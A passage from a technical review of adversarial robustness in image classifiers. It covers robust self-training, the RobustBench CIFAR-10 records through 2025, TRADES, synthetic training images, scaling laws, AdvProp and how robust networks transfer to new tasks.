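| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The weakest 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of test photographs correctly, while a robust network can do no better than guess. The 16 strongest components contain most of the variation but generalise poorly. An ordinary network learned to classify at least 99% of its training photographs from them, but only 43% of the test photographs. So CIFAR-10 has both kinds of feature found in the artificial task, but it also has components of middling strength, which the task lacks. The strongest 512 components together support almost all the accuracy and robustness that the networks reached.

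Prach and Lampert also found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, while longer training on the same photographs helped much less. They proved that, with enough data, a program that gives each input the label of its nearest training example would solve any task that has a robust classifier and features within a fixed range. But the number of examples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that this program would need at least 10³¹ photographs, though more efficient methods need far fewer.

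### How correctly labelled examples can raise the error

A shortage of data easily explains why a model is not robust. Why adversarial training would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs is less obvious, since the altered examples it adds are correctly labeled. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how this loss of accuracy can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

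Their example has three features, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). This example determines the third weight and says nothing about the others. Suppose that the true values of the first two weights are (1, 0), and that these features have variances of 1 and 4 and are uncorrelated. The average squared error on new inputs is then

$$\text{error} = 1\cdot(\hat\theta_1-1)^2 + 4\cdot(\hat\theta_2-0)^2$$

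where the hats mark the learned weights. Mistakes in the second weight count four times as much because the second feature varies more.

Many sets of weights fit the training example exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. They chose this rule because modern networks can also fit their training data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which fit results. With one training example, the first two weights are (0, 0) under this rule. The first is wrong by 1 and the second is correct, so the error is 1.

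We now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. This requires the first two weights to add up to 1 but doesn't determine how to divide the total between them. The minimum-norm solution divides it equally, so both weights become ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value, which lowers its part of the error from 1 to 0.25. The second weight was correct and is now wrong by ½, which adds 4 × 0.25 = 1. The total error rises from 1 to 1.25, even though the true weights fit both examples perfectly.

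Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general formula for the change. Let v be the change in the learned weights after adding examples, w the error that remains in the weights, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the features. Then

$$\text{old error}-\text{new error} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term, which is never negative, measures the benefit of fitting the new examples. The second can be negative because fitting them may introduce mistakes in weights that the data do not determine. In the example, v is (½, ½) and w is (½, −½). The first term is 1.25 and the second is −1.5, so the error rises by 0.25.

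Adding correct examples never raises the error if all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. With variances of 1 and 1, the error here would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. With the true weights (1, 0), the new example raises the error only if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first. The harm also disappears once the examples determine all the weights. Adding (1, −1, 0) with its correct label would reduce the error to zero. A single extra example is also harmless if it lies along one of the natural axes of variation, such as (1, 0, 0) here. The loss therefore comes from the method, and more data or a better rule for choosing among solutions can remove it.

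Another of their examples is closer to adversarial training. The correct output is the input rounded down to a whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, which lie at the front edge of a step. A model that fits the smoothest possible curve to a few of these points produces a straight line, which is nearly right for most inputs. If it trains on the steps from 0 to 4 and must also fit slightly shifted copies of the inputs with the same labels, the curve has to be flat near every training point. When the copies fill a short interval after each point, the curve stays flat beyond the last one and predicts 4 at input 9, where the line correctly predicts 9. For a version of this task, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the error of the model trained with the copies, divided by the error of the model trained without them, grows without limit as the staircase gets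 longer.

### Robust self-training

Photographs are much cheaper to collect than correct labels. Several groups independently proposed using unlabelled photographs to make models robust, among them Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled photographs.
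2. Use it to label the unlabelled photographs. Some of these "pseudo-labels" will be wrong.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a robust method, such as adversarial training or TRADES.

An ordinary classifier can supply the labels because it is accurate on unaltered photographs, even though it is not robust. The new classifier mainly has to learn to give the same answer for a photograph and its altered versions, and it can learn this without the correct label.

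Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the task of Schmidt and colleagues, the method can learn a robust classifier with only as many labelled examples as ordinary learning needs. The additional examples that robustness requires can all be unlabelled, though the total may be larger by a constant factor than with labelled examples alone. The pseudo-labels are right more often than wrong, so averaging enough examples cancels the noise and leaves the true means.

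Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training eliminates the loss of standard accuracy in linear regression. Their version considers only weights that fit the labelled examples and give the same prediction for an input and all its altered versions. It then picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The resulting model's standard error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, noiseless labels, a truly linear relationship, and attacks that never change the correct answer.

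The same rule fixes the earlier case. The extra example still requires the first two weights to add up to 1, but the rule keeps the predictions close to those of the ordinary model, whose weights were (0, 0), instead of keeping the weights small. The second feature varies more than the first, so changing its weight alters predictions more, and the rule therefore puts most of the total on the first weight. Minimising θ₁² + 4θ₂² gives (0.8, 0.2). The error is 0.04 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 1.25 for the minimum-norm solution.

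### Results with 500,000 unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Most of those photographs show things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier to find the 50,000 most suitable photographs for each class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test photograph. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same photographs to compare several training methods at an attack size of 8/255.

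| Training method | Unlabelled photographs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

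Adding the unlabelled photographs to adversarial training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. At least part of the original loss therefore came from how the model was trained. The robust model was 7.9 points less accurate than an ordinary one when neither used the extra photographs, and 4.6 points less accurate when both did. The robust accuracies may be somewhat too high, because they were measured with a single type of attack that is weaker than AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues tuned an attack to their own TRADES model and measured 62.5% robust accuracy.

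The accuracy loss almost disappeared for weaker attacks. With a smaller network and an attack size of 2/255, Raghunathan and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 94.6% after ordinary training, 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. At 1/255, the figures were 94.6%, 94.2% and 95.6%. Robust self-training used extra photographs, which would probably have helped an ordinarily trained network too. They raised the accuracy of the larger network by 1.2 points under ordinary training, and a similar gain here would put the ordinary and self-trained models within about a point of each other.

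Carmon and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the photographs themselves or from information in the pseudo-labels. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and another 531,000 easier ones, all with correct labels. At an attack size of 4/255, training on the core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the easier images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with correct labels. Standard accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 97.5% with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labelled photographs and the 500,000 unlabelled ones produced a more robust model than 50,000 labelled photographs alone.

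Two popular ways of making altered copies of existing photographs improve ordinary models considerably but did almost nothing for robustness. Adding new photographs helped more, though the first 100,000 provided about half the benefit of all 500,000. New photographs still helped, but less, when half of them were random pictures unrelated to the ten classes.

### Whether the loss grows or shrinks with more data

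If too little data causes the loss of standard accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. But in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training examples and lowered it only when there were many.

The two studies mostly measured different things. Tsipras and colleagues saw the early benefit mainly on MNIST, and suggested that ignoring small changes in pixels may matter less for recognising objects in photographs than for reading digits. In their main experiment, they limited the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, though they reported similar results for the per-pixel limit. Raghunathan and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, with between 1,250 and 50,000 training photographs and per-pixel attacks of 1/255 and 2/255.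 They also used different networks and trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked photographs.

The results agree where the settings are most similar. Tsipras and colleagues also trained on such a mixture, using all of CIFAR-10 and an attack size of 2/255, and standard accuracy fell 2.1 points, from 92.2% to 90.1%. Raghunathan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.9 points. The results therefore disagree for smaller training sets, and the difference between digits and photographs may explain much of that disagreement.

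Both patterns could also be parts of a single curve. In work that Raghunathan and colleagues review, Yifei Min and colleagues proved for simplified tasks that the accuracy lost to robust training against a weak attack first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally vanishes. When the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. MNIST might lie on the rising part of such a curve and CIFAR-10 on the falling part. This is a guess, because neither study varied the data set, network and attack size separately.

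More training data may reduce the accuracy loss without eliminating it. When Raghunathan and colleagues increased the training set 40-fold, a loss of about 2 points remained at 2/255. They could not repeat the experiment at 8/255, where the loss on the full data set is about four times as large, because their network was too small to fit training photographs altered that much.

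## Robustness records on the CIFAR-10 images, 2018 to 2026

Researchers most often test robustness on CIFAR-10 at an attack size of 8/255, where adversarial training lowers standard accuracy far more than it does at 2/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models on this test. For each model, it lists the standard accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

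The early entries are Madry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018), Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, and TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) then trained larger networks on extra photographs, and in 2021 Gowal's group replaced those photographs with computer-generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better image generator, and Peng and colleagues (2023) adjusted the network's design.

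Three later results are candidates for the record. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a larger network on more generated images. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to that trained network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, switched to a different type of network. They reported the figures for their model themselves, and the rest come from RobustBench.

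| Year | Model | Additional training images | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary network | None | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
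| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Real | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | *MeanSparse* | 300 million synthetic | 93.60% | 75.28% |
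| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Between 2018 and 2025, robust accuracy rose by about 31 points and standard accuracy by more than 8. Researchers could not have raised both if the 2018 losses had been intrinsic. The newest model is also more accurate on unaltered photographs than the ordinary network in the first row, although that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

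### Which record holds up

The highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table, 75.28%, drops under a stronger attack. *MeanSparse* adds an operation to a trained network. The operation replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small changes. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack calculate which change to each pixel would most increase the network's error, and the operation interferes with that calculation. An adapted attack uses a smooth approximation of the operation instead. According to RobustBench, it lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the operation. Similarly, adding the operation to the network of Peng and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

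The MeanSparse paper had reported a clear benefit even under its developers' own adapted attack, which penalised changes to the features that the operation affects. This result shows how hard it is for a team to rule out every attack on its own defence.

The model of Wu and colleagues is not on the leaderboard, so its robust accuracy figure comes from their own AutoAttack run (74.97% in their text, 74.94% in one of their tables). The model has no added operation that might confuse the attacks, which makes this figure more credible than the one for MeanSparse. Later papers have mostly overlooked it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still rank the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

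Work in 2026 has mainly reduced the computation needed for robust training or improved smaller networks. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added random noise to each picture and then smoothed it before classification. For a small adversarially trained network, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.44% to 86.32%. But random noise makes attacks less reliable, and accuracy was only 62.36% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. With a much larger network, they report the second-highest AutoAttack accuracy, using about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness at test time, because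 adapted attacks often break them. Their own method trains a classifier to match the internal features of an image generator, and it improved both standard and robust accuracy on three image collections.

### TRADES and its β setting

Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that a robust model can fail on an input in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify it correctly but so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push it across:

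$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}$$

A model with 90% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a standard error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%. Plain adversarial training minimises a single loss on altered photographs, which mixes the two kinds of error. TRADES gives each its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

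Here f(x) is the network's output for the photograph x, y is the correct label and x′ is an altered version of the photograph. The first term penalises wrong classifications of unaltered photographs. The second penalises differences between f(x) and f(x′), whether or not the network classified x correctly. β sets the weight of the second term.

Zhang and colleagues varied β on a small network without extra data. Wu and colleagues later did the same on a network trained with 50 million synthetic images.

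| β | 2019 network: standard accuracy | 2019 network: robust accuracy | 2025 network: standard accuracy | 2025 network: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | – | – |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 95.21% | 71.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 94.07% | 71.06% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 6 | – | – | 93.07% | 70.69% |

The robust accuracies for 2019 come from a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so only the trends are comparable. On the 2019 network, increasing β from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, an apparent trade-off. On the 2025 network, increasing β from 2 to 6 lowered both standard accuracy, by 2.1 points, and robust accuracy, by half a point.

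Wang, Pang and colleagues had found that β = 5 gave the highest robust accuracy for WideResNets, the family of image networks that most record holders used. A developer who used that setting on the newer network would have lost 1.8 points of standard accuracy for no benefit. The whole loss would have been method cost, but the developer might have blamed robustness itself. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 for their other CIFAR-10 models because it gave the highest robust accuracy, but it beat β = 2 by only 0.09 points, or 9 of the 10,000 test photographs. Standard accuracy was almost a point higher with β = 2.

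Adversarial training may also lose accuracy because it alters every training photograph equally strongly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, picked out the photographs that a network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack a tenth of the usual size. When they trained with much weaker alterations for these photographs, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the alterations for all the other photographs made the network much less robust. They ran this test on a small network, so it does not show how much accuracy the record models could recover this way.

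### Synthetic photographs

Most of the gains since 2021 have come with images from diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by repeatedly removing noise. Four RobustBench entries use the same WideResNet design with 267 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but they differ in their training images and in other aspects of training. Gowal and colleagues' network reached a standard accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14% without additional images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with extra real photographs. Their later model, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached 88.74% and 66.10%, matching the robustness achieved with real photographs but not the standard accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better generator and raised both figures, to 93.25% and 70.69%.

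It is surprising that synthetic images help, because the generator of Wang, Pang and colleagues learned from CIFAR-10 alone, which is why RobustBench does not count its images as extra data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved for their artificial task that no learning algorithm can be robust with too few examples, and this limit also applies to an algorithm that first generates more examples from the ones it has. The gain from synthetic images therefore means that earlier methods were not close to any such limit on CIFAR-10, and that adversarial training had not extracted all the information about robust classification in the 50,000 photographs.

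Wu and colleagues measured how much their type of network depends on synthetic images. Trained only on the real photographs, it reached 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy against an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. With only synthetic images, the results were almost the same, 94.41% and 73.56%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a model entirely on synthetic images. It reached 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.7% AutoAttack accuracy, which would have been a record a year earlier.

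### Larger networks and transformers

More computing power helped, but only when developers divided it well between the size of the network and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, they trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point more than the larger network, with nearly the same standard accuracy. They then set their record by scaling up both the network and the data, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

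Wu and colleagues replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate. Earlier attempts to train robust transformers on small image collections had been less successful than WideResNets. Trained with 50 million synthetic images, a transformer with 85 million parameters reached 94.35% standard and 71.31% robust accuracy. Both figures were higher than those of the WideResNet three times its size that Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained on images from the same generator. A transformer with 302 million parameters reached 94.75% and 72.17%, and training it five times as long raised these to 95.76% and 74.97%, the figures in the table of records.

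Switching to a transformer worked only in combination with other changes. With the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training) usually used for WideResNets, the smaller transformer reached only 75.06% standard accuracy. Training a WideResNet with the transformer's optimiser made almost no difference. Someone who had tried a transformer with the old optimiser, the old β and only the real photographs would have concluded that transformers lose a lot of standard accuracy when trained to be robust.

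### How much accuracy robust models still lose

Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of 98 robust models from RobustBench with several baselines. The gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Robust models | Baseline | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 | Best ordinary model (99.50%) | 12.01 points |
| 96 with a match | Ordinary model of the same or a similar design | 7.59 points |
| 41 with an exact match | Ordinary model of the same design | 7.92 points |
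| Ten most robust | Best ordinary model (99.50%) | 5.85 points |

Of the 96 matches, 55 are approximate. For example, nobody had published the standard accuracy of the large WideResNet that several record holders used, so Bunzel substituted a smaller WideResNet with 95.34%. The exact matches give a similar average, which suggests that the substitutions did not distort the overall result much, though they could still matter for individual models. The 2023 model of Wang, Pang and colleagues loses only 2.1 points compared with the smaller network, but an ordinary network of its full size might be more accurate than the substitute.

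The baseline networks also used no synthetic training images, while the robust models used up to 300 million, so the matched gap may understate the loss. The average of 7.59 points, however, covers every model since 2018, including many that later methods have surpassed, so it describes the field's history better than it describes the current best models.

The average gap for the ten most robust models, 5.85 points, is more current, but Bunzel ranked them by AutoAttack accuracy. The list therefore includes both versions of MeanSparse and a model whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a stronger attack. Two others, MixedNUTS and a related model, combine a robust network with an ordinary one and have the smallest gaps of all, at 4.31 and 4.27 points. Ranking by the lowest known robust accuracy instead would raise the average gap only slightly, to about 5.98 points.

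Bunzel's newest models date from 2024, so the comparison leaves out the transformer of Wu and colleagues. That transformer is 95.76% accurate, 3.74 points below the best ordinary model. The TRADES model of 2019 was 14.5 points below the best ordinary model of its time. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network in the ordinary way, and it reached 95.29%, 10.4 points more than with TRADES. The robust transformer is now more accurate than that ordinarily trained network, but ordinary networks have improved too.

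Part of the remaining 3.74 points may have nothing to do with robustness, because the best ordinary model may differ from the transformer in design, size and training data. Bunzel found the same 99.50% after excluding models marked as using extra data, but warned that these marks are not fully reliable. A cleaner test would train the same transformer on the same 50 million synthetic images without the adversarial step, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a model. Raghunathan and colleagues found a gap of 4.6 points in their similar test.

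CIFAR-10 is also a favourable case. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Bunzel found that the ten most robust models were on average 21.21 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Wu and colleagues' transformer narrows that gap to 13.6 points, with a standard accuracy of 82.45% and a robust accuracy of 44.07%. On ImageNet, where the usual attack is half as large, the ten most robust models were 13.06 points behind the best ordinary model.

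### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far robust accuracy could rise if developers simply kept adding computing power and images. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

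$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

The constants A, B, a, b and E are fitted. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. The fitted value of E is about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of synthetic images not used in the fit.

Getting close to the plateau would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human robust accuracy, which they also put at about 90%. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to set their record, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. They concluded that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs.

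The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest experiments used about 10²¹ operations, a billion times fewer, so a small error in the fitted exponents would change the estimate greatly. The formula also describes only WideResNets trained with TRADES at β = 5. A year later, a transformer by Wu and colleagues reached a higher robust accuracy with a sixth as many distinct images. The estimate is therefore a forecast for one method, and the plateau near 90% might also change with a different kind of network.

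The plateau also applies only to robust accuracy. A model could in principle classify 99% of unaltered photographs correctly and still be limited to 90% under attack. The scaling laws therefore do not show how much standard accuracy a robust model must lose.

### Attacked photographs that people also misclassify

To find out whether the plateau was a flaw in their formula, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test photographs that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 assigned each attacked photograph to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence high or low. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

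The people classified about 64% of the attacked photographs correctly, roughly 25% less than for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also correctly classified all 7,371 photographs that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling laws predicted.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked photograph as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 photographs were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made the photograph look like an object of another class. The other invalid photographs showed no recognisable object.

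A change of 8/255 can matter more than its size suggests. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack on a robust network concentrates on shapes that people also use to recognize objects. Earlier research also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker can create pictures that lie between the classes, which weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes in CIFAR-10 are too far apart for a small attack to matter.

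The study is too small to give a precise limit. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also misclassified some unaltered photographs, so a few of the 727 may have been unclear from the start. The comparison with the plateau is also inexact, despite the matching figures, because the attacks targeted the model and not the people, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out. An attack designed to mislead people might push their accuracy well below 90%.

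Even if the count of 727 is right, invalid photographs account for only part of the model's errors. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. At least some raters could still recognise the right class in the other 1,902 photographs that the model got wrong.

### Changing the definition of robustness

If an attack alters an image of a horse until it looks like a deer, a model that labels it "deer" is arguably right, but the usual definition of robustness counts the label as an error. Zhang and colleagues built a simple task in which an attack can always change the correct label. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. An attacker who can move the number by ε can always reach a neighbouring strip. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors on unaltered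 inputs but has a robust accuracy of 0%. A classifier that always outputs the same class is right half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more robust by the usual definition.

Pang and colleagues argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the usual definition of robustness, which compares the model's answer for an altered input x′ with the correct label of the original x. They proposed comparing it with the correct label of x′ itself. In the task with the strips, the Bayes-optimal classifier is then also right about every altered input, and the trade-off disappears. In general, under this definition, a model that gave the true probability of each label for every input would be optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

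The new definition is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows the correct label of every altered version, so training still has to assume that most small changes leave the label the same. The human study suggests that changes of up to 8/255 usually do, but not always, and Bartoldson and colleagues saw preliminary signs that the attacks used in training also produce invalid photographs. Training a network to give such a photograph its original label teaches it a wrong label, which could lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

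So far, training for the new definition has not much changed the measured trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. On RobustBench, which tests every model by the usual definition, the larger model of Pang and colleagues has 89.01% standard accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy. A model by Rebuffi and colleagues with the same network design and number of synthetic images has 88.54% and 64.20%. The model of Pang and colleagues needed half as many passes through the training data, but much larger gains on both measures came later from better synthetic images, longer training and a different network.

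## Handling normal and attacked inputs with separate components

Most record-holding robust networks use one set of parameters for every input, whether or not an attacker has altered it. Attacked photographs differ systematically from ordinary ones, so parameters that suit one kind may not suit the other. Some researchers therefore used separate components for the two kinds, either inside one network or by combining two networks.

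### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial examples to try to raise standard accuracy rather than to defend against attackers. They worked mainly with EfficientNets, image networks numbered from B0 (the smallest) to B7. When they trained B3 only on attacked ImageNet photographs, it classified 78.2% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they trained on attacked photographs first and ordinary ones afterwards, B3 came within 0.2 points of its accuracy after ordinary training, and B7 reached 84.8%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. The larger network had evidently learned something from the attacked photographs that helped it classify ordinary ones. But the second stage may have overwritten some of what the network learned in the first, so they looked for a way to train on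 both kinds at once.

They suspected that the obstacle was batch normalization, an operation that many image networks perform between layers. During training, it rescales each internal feature by subtracting the feature's average over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. After training, the network uses stored averages instead. Suppose a feature averages 2 on ordinary photographs and 4 on attacked ones. If the network trains on an even mixture, batch normalization subtracts 3. When the network is then tested only on ordinary photographs, it still subtracts 3, which leaves the feature with an average of −1 instead of the 0 that later layers received in training.

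Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, adds a second, auxiliary set of normalization layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary photographs and attack the network, with the auxiliary layers switched on, to produce altered copies.
2. Run the ordinary photographs through the main normalization layers and the altered copies through the auxiliary ones. Both kinds pass through the same remaining layers.
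3. Add the two losses and adjust all the parameters to reduce the total.

The auxiliary layers add just 0.5% to B7's parameters during training, and the developer removes them afterward.

To isolate the effect of the separate layers, Xie and colleagues also trained networks on the same kind of mixture but with shared normalization layers. The attack size was 4/255, and all figures are standard accuracy on ImageNet. ResNets are an older family of networks.

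| Network | Ordinary training | Mixture, shared layers | Mixture, separate layers (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Training ResNet-152 on both normal and adversarial examples lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points when the two kinds of example shared normalization layers, and raised it by 0.8 points when each kind had its own. The two methods were otherwise identical, so sharing those layers accounted for the whole loss.

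On EfficientNet-B7, however, the mixture improved accuracy even with shared layers, and separating them added only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues suggested that a more capable network can handle both kinds of photograph without separate layers, and that their weak attack made this easier. Earlier studies that found a loss had used stronger attacks, of 16/255. When Xie and colleagues raised the attack size from 4/255 to 6/255, B7's accuracy fell to 85.0% with shared layers and rose to 85.3% with separate ones. They also ran ordinary photographs through the auxiliary layers of trained networks. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in B0 but only 1.9 points in B7, which suggests that the larger network represents the two kinds of photograph more similarly.

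AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of an even larger network, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, at the time the best result without extra training data. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the original method greatly increases the compute needed for training, and presents a version that needs less.

AdvProp does not make a network safe from strong attacks. Xie and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary photographs and on several collections of difficult ones, but did not report robust accuracy. On one collection of unaltered but hard photographs, AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. The finished network processes every input with layers fitted to ordinary photographs, and an attacker can target that network directly. A developer could keep the auxiliary layers for attacked inputs, but would then need a way to recognise those inputs. AdvProp therefore shows that training on adversarial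 examples need not lower standard accuracy, but not that a network can become robust without losing accuracy.

### Robust networks on new tasks

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data, which is called transfer learning. They may train only a new final layer or retrain the whole network. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested 12 image collections and found that robust networks transferred better than standard ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better.

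When Salman and colleagues kept the network fixed, the best robust model had a higher average accuracy than the best ordinary one on all 12 datasets, although some differences were tiny. On CIFAR-10, the robust model reached 95.5% and the ordinary one 81.3%. When they retrained the whole network, the robust model was ahead on nine datasets, tied on one and behind by less than 0.2 points on two. Its lead on CIFAR-10 shrank to one point, 98.7% against 97.7%.

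Robust training can lower a network design's accuracy on one task and raise it on another. In one design, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained against attacks of the same size, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that the loss of ImageNet accuracy partly hides the benefit of robustness.

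Measured as the total (Euclidean) change to an image, the best attack size for training was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that this reflects how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR photographs have little detail, so a network that ignores small changes loses nothing important. When the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to the size of CIFAR-10 images and enlarged them again, the datasets behaved much more alike.

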